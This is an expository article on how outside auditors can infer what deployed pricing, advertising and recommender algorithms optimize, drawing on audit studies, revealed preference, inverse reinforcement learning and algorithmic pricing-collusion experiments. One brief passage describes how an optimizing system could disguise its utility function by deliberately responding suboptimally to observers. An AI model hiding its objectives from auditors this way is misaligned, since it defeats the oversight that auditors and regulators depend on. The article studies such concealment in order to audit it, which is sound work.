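# Inferring what deployed commercial algorithms optimize from outside observation

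## What does it mean to say that a deployed algorithm optimizes something?

Companies use algorithms to set prices, choose which advertisement a person sees, and order the posts, videos and products on a screen. Most of these systems are optimizers in a loose sense, because they score each available option and pick the one with the highest score. The companies rarely publish what the score measures. Those who would like to know include a competition authority that sees two rival shops raise their prices together, a researcher whose test account fills up with diet videos, and a customer who finds a marketplace's own brand at the top of every search. Usually they can observe only the system's behavior. An outside audit is a study of a system through its inputs and outputs, without access to its code, internal data or staff.

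Auditors have not always tried to infer what an algorithm optimizes. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025) adopts a definition from Metaxa and colleagues, who describe an audit as repeated querying of an algorithm "in order to draw inferences about its opaque inner workings". *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021), a review of 62 audits, instead defines an audit as a study of a public system "for potential problematic behavior". An auditor with this second aim can show that an image search returns sexist pictures and learn almost nothing about what the search engine maximizes.

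### From predictions to decisions

A pricing system that maximizes profit or revenue needs a forecast of how much it will sell at each price, and a rule for choosing among the prices. Suppose an online shop pays $6 for each kettle, and its model predicts 100 sales a week at $10, 70 at $12 and 45 at $14. Weekly profit would be $400, $420 and $360, so a system that maximizes profit charges $12. Weekly revenue would be $1,000, $840 and $630, so a system that maximizes revenue charges $10. Simpler software uses no forecast and follows a fixed rule, such as staying 1% below the cheapest rival.

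An advertising system typically runs an auction whenever a slot opens on somebody's screen. Advertisers have said in advance whom they want to reach and what they will pay. The platform predicts how likely the person is to click or buy, combines that prediction with the bids, and shows the winning ad. Auction rules vary. *Antitrust, Amazon, and Algorithmic Auditing* (Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) describes how Amazon fills the sponsored places among its search results through second-price auctions, in which the winner pays about what the runner-up bid. When an auction uses predictions, two people whom an advertiser targeted identically can still see different ads.

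Recommenders have more stages. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the "For You" timeline of X through code that the company published. The system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts from accounts the user follows and from strangers. A model then predicts 15 probabilities for each post, such as the chance that the user will like it, reply to it or repost it. The system multiplies each probability by a ranking weight and adds the results into one score, which it then adjusts for other factors. With the default settings in the code, for example, a reply from a stranger keeps only about 56% of its score. Filters before and after the ranking remove posts that are too old, already seen or flagged as unsafe, and a last stage mixes in advertisements.

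In *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), Meßmer and Degeling put moderation at the start of this sequence, since a post that automated moderation blocks never becomes a candidate. When a post is missing from a feed, an outsider can't tell from the feed alone whether moderation blocked it, no retrieval method picked it up, or it scored badly.

The broad outline of all this is public. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* argues that public debate treats such systems as unknowable black boxes when a lot is known about how they operate. Companies keep the details secret, and those details largely determine what a system optimizes.

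### Four senses of "what it optimizes"

Take an invented social app. The company says that its feed helps people keep up with what matters to them, and this is its stated aim. Its engineers trained a model on past clicks and sort posts by the predicted chance of a click. The coded objective, meaning the quantity that the designers programmed or trained the system to maximize, is therefore clicks. (Strictly, the model only minimizes its prediction errors. The sorting step is what turns the predictions into a pursuit of clicks.)

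Later a safety team added a filter that removes any post a classifier flags as dangerous. Later still, an advertising team added a multiplier, which raises posts after which people tend to scroll on to the next ad and lowers posts that send them off to other websites. One user's candidates might then look like this:

| Post | Chance of a click | Safety filter | Ad multiplier | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
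| Miracle-cure rumor | 0.12 | fails | n/a | n/a |
| Newspaper article | 0.10 | passes | 0.8 | 0.080 |
| Comedy clip | 0.08 | passes | 1.3 | 0.104 |
| Friend's wedding photo | 0.06 | passes | 1.0 | 0.060 |

Ranking by clicks alone would put the rumor first and the clip third, but the deployed feed puts the clip first and leaves out the rumor. A system's effective objective is the goal or set of goals that best accounts for how the whole system behaves. For this feed, it is something like clicks plus advertising revenue among posts that pass the filter. The filter is a constraint, a limit the system must respect while maximizing.

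These systems can also have outcomes that nobody wrote into them. The newspaper loses readers, some users regret the evenings they spent watching comedy clips, and a genuine warning about a medicine disappears because the classifier misread it. The stated aim may even be sincere, if the company believes that people click on what matters to them.

The distinction between the coded and the effective objective depends partly on who added each part of the system and when. If the engineers had put the ad multiplier into the first version of the score, it would count as part of the coded objective. An outsider cannot see this history and observes only the combined result.

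The practices of real companies give some reason to keep the senses separate. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute holds that companies tune their feeds to maximize measures such as session length, engagement and return visits, because these indicate attention that they can sell to advertisers. Engagement means recorded behavior such as clicks, likes, replies and viewing time. It is a poor guide to what people say they want, at least on politics. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports that Twitter's users did not prefer the political tweets that its engagement-based algorithm selected for them.

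### Why harm does not reveal an aim

In 2012 YouTube let anyone who uploaded a video mark it as a "response" to another one, a feature meant to encourage conversation. Marking a video this way presumably made YouTube more likely to recommend it to people who had just watched the original. A group of women known as the "reply girls" found that they could earn advertising money by marking videos with their cleavage in the thumbnail as responses to whatever topical video was popular. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014), which set out the main designs for auditing platforms, argues that this tactic could lead a recommender to respond to an interest in politics with pictures of breasts. The paper acknowledges that this is extrapolation, since nobody had studied the effects. The mechanism is still plausible, and it doesn't require anyone at the company to intend harm.

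The Ada Lovelace Institute (2021), a British research body, says that a regulator who reads a company's source code is very unlikely to find the line responsible for misbehavior, because misbehavior often emerges only when the system runs. *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* (2025) reports that discrimination can likewise arise from the learning process without anyone having coded it.

Researchers at Twitter compared users who had the algorithmic timeline with a control group who did not, and found that the algorithm amplified mainstream right-wing posts more than mainstream left-wing ones. Meßmer and Degeling consider this reliable evidence of what the system amplified, but think it doesn't explain why. They cite a later scraping study which suggests that more people interact with posts from the mainstream right, in part to mock them. If that is correct, an objective with no political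 content was enough to produce a political skew.

Sometimes an algorithm's aim is what its output suggests. American Airlines owned SABRE, a reservation system that travel agents used to book flights with many airlines. Agents and competitors became suspicious when they noticed that the first flight listed was often an American Airlines flight, and often longer and more expensive than the alternatives. Sandvig and colleagues recount that the airline's president, Robert Crandall, told the US Congress that preferential display of its own flights was "the competitive raison d'etre" of the system. His testimony, rather than the listings, settled the question of intent.

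Executives rarely make such admissions, and without one the same pattern can have more than one explanation. Dash and colleagues point out that when Amazon's pages steer shoppers towards Amazon's products, the company may be discriminating against independent sellers or responding to what shoppers like. Often no neutral design exists to compare the page with. Asking what shoppers "truly" prefer may not help either, because the design shapes their preferences.

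A system can satisfy its users and still harm others. Edelman found in 2010 that Google returned its own Google Health first for health-related keywords, apparently through hard-coded rules. Users might have been just as happy with that page as with another, but the practice harmed Google's competitors. A persistent harm establishes only that either the company did not measure it or the system gave too little weight to avoiding it.

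### What an auditor can control

Audits of algorithms grew out of field experiments on discrimination, in which researchers sent employers equivalent résumés under names such as Emily and Lakisha. Sandvig and colleagues applied the idea to platforms and described five designs: reading the code, asking users what they saw, scraping, sock-puppet accounts and crowdsourcing. Bandy adds the "carrier puppet", an impersonated user whose actions affect the real system and possibly other people. *WEIRD Audits?* (Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak, 2024) reviews 176 audits of online platforms and classifies them mainly by whether they model a particular kind of user. *How to investigate algorithmic-driven risks in online platforms and search engines?* (Panigutti, Fano Yela and colleagues, 2025) sorts audits by four purposes, of which only reverse engineering bears directly on objectives. Auditors can reverse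 engineer a system with no knowledge of its internals or with partial knowledge of its stages.

When assessing a method for inferring an algorithm's objective, it is useful to ask which inputs the auditor sets and which the auditor cannot observe.

**Scraping** means sending a platform automated requests and saving what comes back. The auditor chooses the queries and their timing, but can't see what a person with a long history on the platform would have seen, or what the system evaluated and left out. Scraping is by far the most common method; Urman and colleagues count 87 studies that scraped without modeling any particular user. It suits pages that look the same to everyone. For example, *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* followed Reddit's r/popular feed for 11 months without simulating any users.

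**Sock-puppet accounts** are accounts that researchers run, often with software, to imitate users. The auditor controls each account's entire history. In one YouTube study that Meßmer and Degeling describe, Haroon and colleagues trained 100,000 such accounts, each on 100 videos of one political leaning. The auditor also controls timing. Bandy and Diakopoulos (2019), in *Auditing News Curation Systems*, collected stories from Apple News on several devices within the same second, so that differences between devices could not be due to changes in the news. It is unclear whether platforms treat these accounts as they would treat people, since some systems may detect them and respond differently.

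**Panels of real users** consist of volunteers who install a browser extension or donate their data. They give the auditor authentic histories but little control beyond recruitment and, in some designs, which searches people run. The histories are incomplete, since hardly anyone can hand over everything an old account ever watched, and volunteers differ from other users in unknown ways. Bandy and Diakopoulos used a crowd to measure how much Apple News personalizes in practice, but returned to a simulated device for their longer data collection because the crowd did not deliver data consistently. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising and the profiling of minors on TikTok, describes the choice between bots and real users as still the main one in the field.

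In a **paired experiment**, the auditor creates two accounts, queries or ads that differ in only one feature and compares the results. The auditor also compares an identical pair to measure how much two copies differ by chance, and any gap beyond that is the effect of the feature. In an example cited by Panigutti and colleagues, Boeker and Urman used pairs of TikTok profiles to test the effects of language, location and several kinds of interaction. Following an account changed the recommendations most. In advertising, the auditor buys both ads and so controls their text, images, audience and budget, but not the rival bids or the platform's predictions. All ten studies that Urman and colleagues class as "repurposing" a platform's own tools concern ad delivery.

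An auditor can experiment with a platform's own settings. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one recommender option that does not rely on profiling, so an auditor can compare the same account with profiling on and off. Auditors do not know what else the switch changes. It may affect which items are considered for recommendation as well as their order, and Panigutti and colleagues suggest testing whether such options are truly non-personalized. Meßmer and Degeling insist that even a chronological timeline is not neutral, so the comparison measures one design against another, with no neutral baseline.

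Bekavac and Mayer write that methods of this kind can show that a system behaves in a certain way, but not why. That seems slightly too strong, because a good paired experiment answers one sort of "why" by showing which input caused a difference in behavior. It doesn't show what purpose the difference serves.

### Identification is not a matter of sample size

An auditor can fail to reach an answer for two reasons, which call for different remedies. The first is too little data. In *Invisible to the Machine*, a study funded by a company with a commercial interest in the subject, Pitenin (2026) collected 2,208 answers from four AI assistants that recommended cafés, restaurants and bars in Bali. The answers varied from run to run, but repeats two weeks later differed from the originals about as much as same-day repeats did, so the variation was due to chance and not a change in the systems.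 An auditor can reduce this kind of noise by averaging over more runs.

Venues with their own website had nearly twice the odds of appearing in an assistant's answer, but Pitenin observed the market and did not assign websites at random. The websites may have led the assistants to name these venues, or the venues may differ in other ways that affect the answers. Collecting more answers of the same kind, however many, would not settle which explanation is correct.

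This second obstacle is a failure of identification. An objective is identified when the available data, however plentiful, fit only one value of it, and partially identified when they rule out some values but leave more than one. In the kettle shop example, suppose a researcher knows the three sales forecasts, sees the price of $12 and assumes that the shop maximizes profit. Any unit cost between about $5.33 and $8.40 makes $12 the best of the three prices, so the researcher can narrow the cost to that range but can't determine it exactly. If demand shifts from week to week, the new prices can narrow the range further.

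Now suppose the shop may also want market share, and its software adds a bonus to the profit from each sale. A kettle that costs the shop $8 and carries a $2 bonus would have exactly the same price as one that costs $6 and carries no bonus, whatever the demand. An observer can therefore infer only the cost minus the bonus from prices. An invoice from the kettle's manufacturer would show the cost, and the observer could then calculate the bonus.

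An auditor may not know which obstacle they face, because companies change their systems during data collection. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier audits and found that many results did not reproduce. TikTok might have changed its recommender in the meantime, or the original studies might have been flawed, for instance because their bots watched a smaller share of the videos they were supposed to like than of the irrelevant ones.

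## When does behavior determine an objective, even in principle?

In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of consumers, now called revealed preference, that used only their purchases and assumed nothing about their feelings. A shopper who buys one basket of goods when another is affordable reveals a preference for the first. If the shopper later buys the second basket when the first is affordable, the two choices conflict. The approach needs only prices, a budget and a record of purchases, so it applies just as well to a program that spends money.

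### What a consistent buyer reveals

Suppose a program spends $100 a day on advertising slots. On Monday a slot in a feed costs $1 and a slot before a video costs $2, and the program buys 50 feed slots and 25 video slots. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and it buys 25 feed slots and 50 video slots. Each day's purchase would have cost $125 on the other day, over the budget, so the choices don't conflict.

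Suppose it had instead bought 20 feed slots and 40 video slots on Monday, then 40 feed slots and 20 video slots on Tuesday. Each purchase would have cost only $80 on the other day, so on both days the program could have made the other day's purchase and had $20 left. No fixed goal that treats more slots as better can explain both choices.

Over many days a conflict can run through a longer chain, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat published a test that catches every such chain. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, gives a modern statement of it. Let $p_t$ be the prices on day $t$ and $x_t$ the quantities bought. Some utility function that rises with every good explains the whole record if and only if there are numbers $u_t$ and $\lambda_t > 0$ such that, for every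 pair of days $s$ and $t$,

$$u_s \le u_t + \lambda_t\, p_t \cdot (x_s - x_t).$$

Here $u_t$ stands for the utility of day $t$'s purchase and $\lambda_t$ for the value of an extra dollar on that day. A computer can check quickly whether such numbers exist. If they do, one utility function that explains the record is

$$U(x) = \min_t \left\{ u_t + \lambda_t\, p_t \cdot (x - x_t) \right\}.$$

The function this recipe gives is only one of many that fit the same behavior. For the advertising program, with $f$ feed slots and $v$ video slots, the recipe can give the smaller of $f + 2v$ and $2f + v$, but the product $f \times v$ explains Monday and Tuesday equally well. If a feed slot costs $1 on Wednesday and a video slot costs $2.50, a program that maximizes the product will buy 50 feed slots and 20 video slots, while one that maximizes the other function will buy 100 feed slots and no video slots.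 Chen and Kılınç-Karzan (2021), in *Online Convex Optimization Perspective for Learning from Dynamically Revealed Preferences*, call it a main shortcoming of the classic method that a utility function can explain every past action and still predict the next one badly.

Wednesday's purchase would separate these two functions, and further days would rule out others, but a finite record always leaves a set of functions that fit. No such record can separate some of them, because doubling or squaring a positive utility function keeps the ranking of purchases the same and so changes no choice. The test also assumes that more is better. Without that assumption, a constant utility function, which makes every purchase equally good, would explain any record.

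A program can pass the test without maximizing anything. For example, the fixed rule "spend half the budget on each kind of slot" produces exactly the purchases of Monday and Tuesday. The product $f \times v$ may then fairly describe the program's effective objective, but the program has no coded objective.

The method also works on machines that make no purchases. Krishnamurthy applies it to a military radar that adjusts its signals to what it tracks. A drone's maneuvers serve as the prices, and the radar's responses serve as the purchases. The drone's operator chooses the maneuvers, much as an auditor chooses the inputs of a test account. Krishnamurthy also considers how a radar could disguise its utility function by responding slightly worse than it could. Chen and Kılınç-Karzan exclude this possibility by assuming that the agent has no reason to hide its preferences, which is reasonable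 for a viewer choosing films but less so for a company under investigation.

### Rewards that explain the same behavior

A purchase in these examples doesn't affect later ones, but a recommender may show a video partly because it affects whether the viewer comes back tomorrow. Inverse reinforcement learning deals with such sequences of decisions. It starts with a set of states (a user's history, for instance), the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. The system receives a reward at each step and maximizes the total, with a reward one step later counting only $\gamma$ times as much, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1. The observer knows everything except the reward and tries to infer it from the system's policy, which is what the system does in each state.

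Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described all the rewards that make a given policy optimal. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and write it as a list $R$. Let $P_*$ hold the probabilities of moving between states under the observed actions, and $P_a$ the probabilities under some other action $a$. The observed policy is optimal exactly when, for every $a$,

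$$(P_* - P_a)\,(I - \gamma P_*)^{-1} R \ge 0.$$

The factor $(I - \gamma P_*)^{-1} R$ is the long-run value of each state if the system carries on as observed. The inequality therefore means that switching to another action never leads to better states on average. Setting $R$ to zero everywhere satisfies it, as does any constant, because every action is then equally good. To get a more useful answer, Ng and Russell suggested picking the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule is a convention, and the behavior itself provides no evidence for it.

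Some of the other candidates look like substantive goals. Give each state $s$ an arbitrary number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and change the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ as follows:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Consider an app whose users are either casual or regular. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9, and let the potential be 0 for casual users and 10 for regular ones. The formula then adds a bonus of 9 when a casual user becomes regular, a penalty of 1 for each later period in which the user stays regular, and a penalty of 10 if the user lapses. The discounted penalties for staying regular forever add up to exactly 9, and if the user lapses, the penalty for lapsing cancels whatever is left of the bonus. These added rewards therefore have no effect on what the app does, although anyone who read them in a table would probably conclude that the company was trying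 to get people hooked.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that such changes, known as potential-based shaping, never alter the optimal policy. The only other change guaranteed to preserve it in every environment is multiplying all rewards by a positive number. In a single known environment, even more reward functions fit the same behavior. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) showed in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that one can assign almost any long-run values to the states and penalize the rejected actions by any amount without changing the optimal policy, so a perfect maximizer's choices show which action it ranks first but not by how much.

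### What noise adds

An observer can learn more about a system's objective if the system sometimes picks the second-best option, because the frequency of those choices indicates how far apart the options are in value. In the usual model, the probability of an action rises exponentially with its long-run value, so the system switches more often between options that are close in value. If it prefers item A to B 73% of the time and C to D 95% of the time, the gap in value is about three times as large for the second pair. Skalse and colleagues found that noisy comparisons are less ambiguous than perfectly accurate ones for the same reason, but they caution that the result relies heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data.

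For this model, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, derived a formula for every reward that fits a given policy. Write $\pi(a|s)$ for the probability of action $a$ in state $s$, $T(s'|s,a)$ for the probability that it leads to $s'$, and $\lambda$ for the amount of randomness. Then

$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\, v(s'),$$

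where $v$ is any function of the state whatsoever. Each choice of $v$ gives a different reward and the same behavior. (The terms with $v$ are a shaping term again, with $\Phi = -v$.) In an environment with 1,000 states and 10 actions there are 10,000 unknown rewards. The policy supplies 9,000 independent numbers, since the probabilities in each state must sum to 1, and 1,000 remain free however long anybody watches.

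Researchers can narrow the set of rewards that fit the observed behavior by making assumptions about the true reward. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, looks for rewards with a simple structure, such as ones that are zero almost everywhere. If the true reward lacks that structure, the narrower set excludes it.

### Why varied environments help

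Suppose a video app keeps recommending a tutorial that people watch for three minutes over a prank clip that they watch for five. The app may add a bonus to the scores of tutorials, or it may count only minutes watched and predict that tutorials will bring viewers back. An auditor could run two groups of sock-puppet accounts, one that returns the next day only after seeing a tutorial and one that returns whatever it saw. If the app detects the difference and switches to pranks for the second group, the predicted return visits explain its earlier choice. If it keeps showing tutorials to both groups, a bonus becomes more plausible.

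Cao and colleagues proved a general version of this. Take two environments with the same reward but different transition probabilities or discount factors. The formula for the reward must give the same answer in both, so

$$\lambda \log \frac{\pi_1(a|s)}{\pi_2(a|s)} = \Big[\gamma_1 \sum_{s'} T_1(s'|s,a)\, v_1(s') - v_1(s)\Big] - \Big[\gamma_2 \sum_{s'} T_2(s'|s,a)\, v_2(s') - v_2(s)\Big].$$

The left side is observable. The right side has two unknowns per state, $v_1(s)$ and $v_2(s)$, and there is one equation for each action in each state. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, there are 10,000 equations for 2,000 unknowns. If the environments differ enough, the equations determine the reward up to an added constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies the same question for pairs and triples of environments and finds that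 no amount of observation can determine that constant. This ambiguity is harmless because adding the same constant to every reward changes no decision.

The environments must differ substantially. Cao and colleagues note that when the equations are nearly redundant, small errors in the estimated policies cause large errors in the inferred reward. For systems that choose without noise, they cite work by Amin, Singh and others showing that a series of suitably chosen environments can identify a reward that depends only on the state, up to scale and an added constant.

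All these results assume that the observer knows how each environment works and that the reward is the same in every environment. An auditor who compares an app in two countries therefore has to ask whether the company gave both versions the same objective.

### A ranking with two weights

Many feeds can be treated more simply, as a series of one-step choices by score. Suppose a feed scores each post as $a$ times the predicted chance of a like plus $b$ times the predicted chance of a reply, with $a$ positive, and suppose for now that the auditor knows the predictions. Post X has a 0.10 chance of a like and a 0.01 chance of a reply. Post Y has chances of 0.06 and 0.03. The feed puts X above Y, so

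$$0.10a + 0.01b > 0.06a + 0.03b, \quad\text{and therefore}\quad \frac{b}{a} < 2.$$

The same feed puts post V, with chances of 0.05 and 0.02, above post W, with 0.06 and 0.01:

$$0.05a + 0.02b > 0.06a + 0.01b, \quad\text{and therefore}\quad \frac{b}{a} > 1.$$

A reply is thus worth between one and two likes. To narrow the range, the auditor can look for a pair of posts whose order depends on whether the ratio exceeds 1.5. For example, one post might have a 0.08 chance of a like and a 0.01 chance of a reply, and the other 0.05 and 0.03. Each such pair halves the range, so ten reduce it to about a thousandth of its original width. The auditor can't recover the absolute size of the weights, because weights of 10 and 15 produce the same order as weights of 1 and 1.5. X's published code combines 15 predicted outcomes, which would leave 14 ratios to find.

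*Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives a parallel example with sequences of actions. An agent moves across a grid of white and shaded cells, with an unknown reward for entering each color. The observed policy implies that neither reward is positive and that a shaded cell is at least 2.539 times as bad as a white one. Every pair of rewards that meets these two conditions fits the policy, so the policy doesn't determine how bad a shaded cell is beyond that minimum.

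Now suppose that on this feed the predicted chance of a reply is always a tenth of the predicted chance of a like. The score becomes $(a + b/10)$ times the chance of a like, so the feed ranks posts by likes as long as $a + b/10$ is positive. A feed that ignores replies, one that values a reply at 50 likes and one that slightly penalizes replies all produce identical rankings. More posts of this kind would not help the auditor, who needs posts that break the pattern, such as questions that draw many replies and few likes.

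Real auditors also do not see the feed's predictions. If V received 50 likes and 20 replies per thousand views, they might use 0.05 and 0.02 instead. But the feed made its prediction for one particular user, whose predicted chance of liking V may have been 0.07. If so, the order of V and W implies only that $0.01a + 0.01b$ is positive, which is true for any two positive weights. The lower limit of 1 then no longer holds, and the true ratio could be 0.5.

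### Systems that learn, look ahead or change

So far we have assumed that the system has a finished policy and a stable goal. Pricing software that is still learning may act on a mistaken forecast. The kettle shop with a unit cost of $6 maximizes profit by charging $12, because it sells 70 kettles a week at that price. If its software estimates only 60 sales at $12, it will forecast a profit of $360 at that price and $400 at $10. It will then charge $10, which is also the price that maximizes revenue. An auditor with an accurate forecast of demand would infer that the software maximizes revenue, when its objective is profit and it has not yet learned what demand is.

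Even watching the whole learning process sometimes can't resolve this. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that a learner that receives shaping rewards makes the same updates, given the same experience, as one that receives none but starts with correspondingly higher or lower estimates of what its actions are worth. Under a broad class of decision rules, the two also behave indistinguishably. If a new pricing system favors high prices from its first day, an outsider may be unable to tell whether it receives an extra reward for high prices or started with an optimistic estimate of their value.

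Random errors in optimization cause little trouble if the observer knows their distribution. Systematic errors are harder to separate from goals. For example, a system that maximizes a score behaves identically to one that tries to minimize it but always picks the highest-scoring option by mistake. Researchers have tried to infer the reward and the decision process together from the same behavior, but Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that preferring the simplest joint explanation doesn't rule out degenerate answers like this one.

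An observer who ignores an algorithm's foresight will mistake investments in future reward for goals in themselves. Cao and colleagues point out that many methods of inverse reinforcement learning implicitly assume that the agent ignores future rewards. Applied to the video app, such a method would infer that tutorials are intrinsically rewarding even if the app optimized only total viewing time. The way the algorithm discounts future rewards matters too. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) observes that the main results on ambiguity all assume exponential discounting, in which each step of delay shrinks a reward by the same factor. A company that optimizes viewing time over the next seven days and ignores everything after that does not discount this way.

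A constraint can produce the same behavior as a preference. Suppose one feed maximizes likes but may fill no more than 20% of its places with political posts. Another has no cap but subtracts a fixed penalty from the score of every political post, which on an ordinary day also reduces the political share to 20%. The two feeds can look identical to an auditor who samples only ordinary days. During an election campaign, when popular political posts are plentiful, the share will stay at 20% under the cap but rise under the fixed penalty.

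A company may also retrain its system or change its weights during a study. Suppose a reply is worth half a like in March and three likes in May. In March the auditor sees X ranked above Y and correctly concludes that a reply is worth less than two likes. In May the auditor sees V ranked above W and correctly concludes that a reply is worth more than one like. The pooled data look consistent and imply that a reply is worth between one and two likes, which was true in neither month. Repeating the March comparison in May would have exposed the change, because Y would then have ranked above X.

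### Confident and wrong

In each of these cases, the observer has the wrong model of how the system turns its objective into choices. Statisticians call this misspecification, and more data can make it worse by making the observer more confident in a wrong answer. If the feed's predictions of replies are always three times the public reply rates, an auditor who uses the public rates will get a ratio three times too high. With a hundred thousand pairs of posts, the auditor will get the same wrong ratio with a very small margin of error.

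Observers are often wrong about which options were available, and this can lead them to infer the wrong objective. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper packet with more peanuts will infer that they prefer flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts. The same error can occur with feeds. If a safety filter removes a popular rumor before the ranking begins, an auditor who believes the ranking rejected it will count its absence as evidence that the ranking doesn't optimize for clicks.

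The researchers simulated such errors. A simulated person chose the best route across a grid from a limited list, and a robot inferred the person's reward from that choice while assuming a different list. A robot whose list left out some of the person's options tended to be overconfident, while one whose list included options the person never had tended to be underconfident. In the typical trial, the error did not change the robot's later behavior, and some errors cancelled out on average. The worst results came when the two lists only partly overlapped and the best route was on the robot's list alone. The loss could then be ten times the largest loss in the neighboring cases, and at the extreme the robot inferred the opposite of the true reward.

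*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines how wrong an observer's model of behavior can be before its conclusions lose their guarantee. A model that assumes perfect optimization tolerates no error. The two standard noisy models still recover the right ordering of policies if the observer misjudges the amount of noise, but not if the observer makes any other mistake. The paper also measures the distance between the true and inferred rewards on a scale from 0, for rewards that order all policies identically, to 1. If the observer is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or about how actions lead from one state to another, no distance below 0.5 can be guaranteed.

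The app with casual and regular users shows why small errors in the discount factor matter. With a factor of 0.9, the bonus of 9 and the later charges cancel. With 0.95, the same table gives a net loss of 10 for a new regular user, and with 0.8 it gives a net gain of 5. Because the potentials can be arbitrarily large, a small error in the discount factor can produce an arbitrarily large loss or gain.

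These are worst cases, and they may overstate the practical danger. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model of behavior caused large errors, but the errors shrank as the model improved. Another of Skalse and Abate's negative results, about small errors in the observed policy, relies on rewards very close to zero, which they consider unlikely in practice. Many commercial algorithms also rank by an explicit score, so an assumption about how they choose is more likely to be roughly right than any simple theory of human decisions. However, outsiders usually know much less about the inputs to that score.

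### What an auditor would need

An auditor can infer an objective from behavior if they know what the system could have chosen and can observe or control every input to the score. Those inputs must vary independently of one another. The auditor also needs a correct account of how the system chooses, including its noise, time horizon and constraints, and the objective must stay fixed while circumstances change. The candidate objectives must come from a limited family, such as weighted sums of a few known predictions. When all these conditions hold, the auditor can estimate the ratio of the weights in the two-weight feed to any desired precision.

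If some of the information needed to identify an objective is missing, a second kind of evidence may help more than a larger sample. Skalse and colleagues proved that two sources of data together narrow the set of possible rewards further than either does alone, provided that each rules out some rewards that the other cannot. They also found that most kinds of behavioral data from a single environment leave much the same ambiguity. A researcher studying a pricing algorithm would learn more about its objective from an invoice, or from a market with different customers, than from another year of the same price data.

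How narrow the set of fitting objectives must be depends on the question. An auditor who wants to predict what a feed will show similar users next week, with similar posts, can use any objective that fits, provided the fit covers the comparisons that will come up. A regulator who plans to change the rules needs a narrower set, because rewards that agree on observed behavior can lead to different policies in a new environment or under an added constraint (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025). *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* proposes using an average of the rewards that fit, which gives a definite prediction but does not establish which reward is the true one. For the feed that ranked X above Y and V above W, ratios of 1.2 and 1.8 fit equally well. If a new rule brought in many pairs of posts like the one that tests for 1.5, the two ratios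 would rank the posts in each pair in opposite orders.

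## What have algorithmic collusion experiments shown about objectives and outcomes?

An outsider who infers a seller's objective from its prices can rarely check whether the inference is right. In a simulated market, the experimenters set the objective themselves, usually the seller's own profit, and can compare it with what someone who saw only the prices would infer. Economists originally ran these experiments to learn whether pricing software could reach supracompetitive prices, those above the level that independent competition would produce, without any agreement between sellers. Competition law mostly targets explicit agreements, so it would largely not cover such a case.

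### How a Q-learning seller works

Most of the experiments use Q-learning, a trial-and-error method from the 1980s. The seller's program keeps a table with a row for each situation it can recognize and a column for each price it can charge. An entry estimates the total profit from charging that price in that situation and choosing well afterwards, with later profit counting for less. The program starts with arbitrary entries and no knowledge of demand. In each period it goes through four steps:

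1. It finds the row for the current situation.
2. It charges the price with the highest entry, except that now and then it explores by picking a price at random.
3. It records its profit and the situation that comes next.
4. It corrects the entry it has just used and leaves all the others alone.

Write $Q(s,p)$ for the entry for price $p$ in situation $s$, $\pi$ for the profit just earned, $s'$ for the next situation and $\gamma$ for the discount factor. The correction is

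$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,p) = (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,p) + \alpha\left[\pi + \gamma \max_{p'} Q(s',p')\right],$$

where $\alpha$, the learning rate, sets how far one experience moves the estimate.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put two such programs in a market for similar but not identical products, each costing 1 to make. If each seller sets its most profitable price given the other's current price, both end up charging about 1.47, and each earns about 22 per 100 potential customers. A single owner of both products would charge about 1.92 and earn about 34 on each. The programs could choose among 15 prices, from just below the competitive level to just above the monopoly level. They remembered only the last pair of prices, which makes 225 possible situations and, with 15 prices to choose from in each, 3,375 entries.

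Suppose both sellers charged 1.78 last period and do so again, earning 32 each. With a learning rate of 0.15, a discount factor of 0.95 and a current entry of 500, the new entry is 0.85 × 500 + 0.15 × (32 + 0.95 × 500), or about 501. If both sellers stayed at 1.78 forever, the entry would rise slowly towards 640, the discounted value of earning 32 in every period. Learning is slow because each period changes only one entry by a small amount. The researchers let each pair play until neither program's preferred price in any situation had changed for 100,000 periods, which typically took several hundred thousand periods or more.

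To compare results, they measured how much of the possible gain from monopoly the sellers had captured:

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{average profit} - \text{competitive profit}}{\text{monopoly profit} - \text{competitive profit}}.$$

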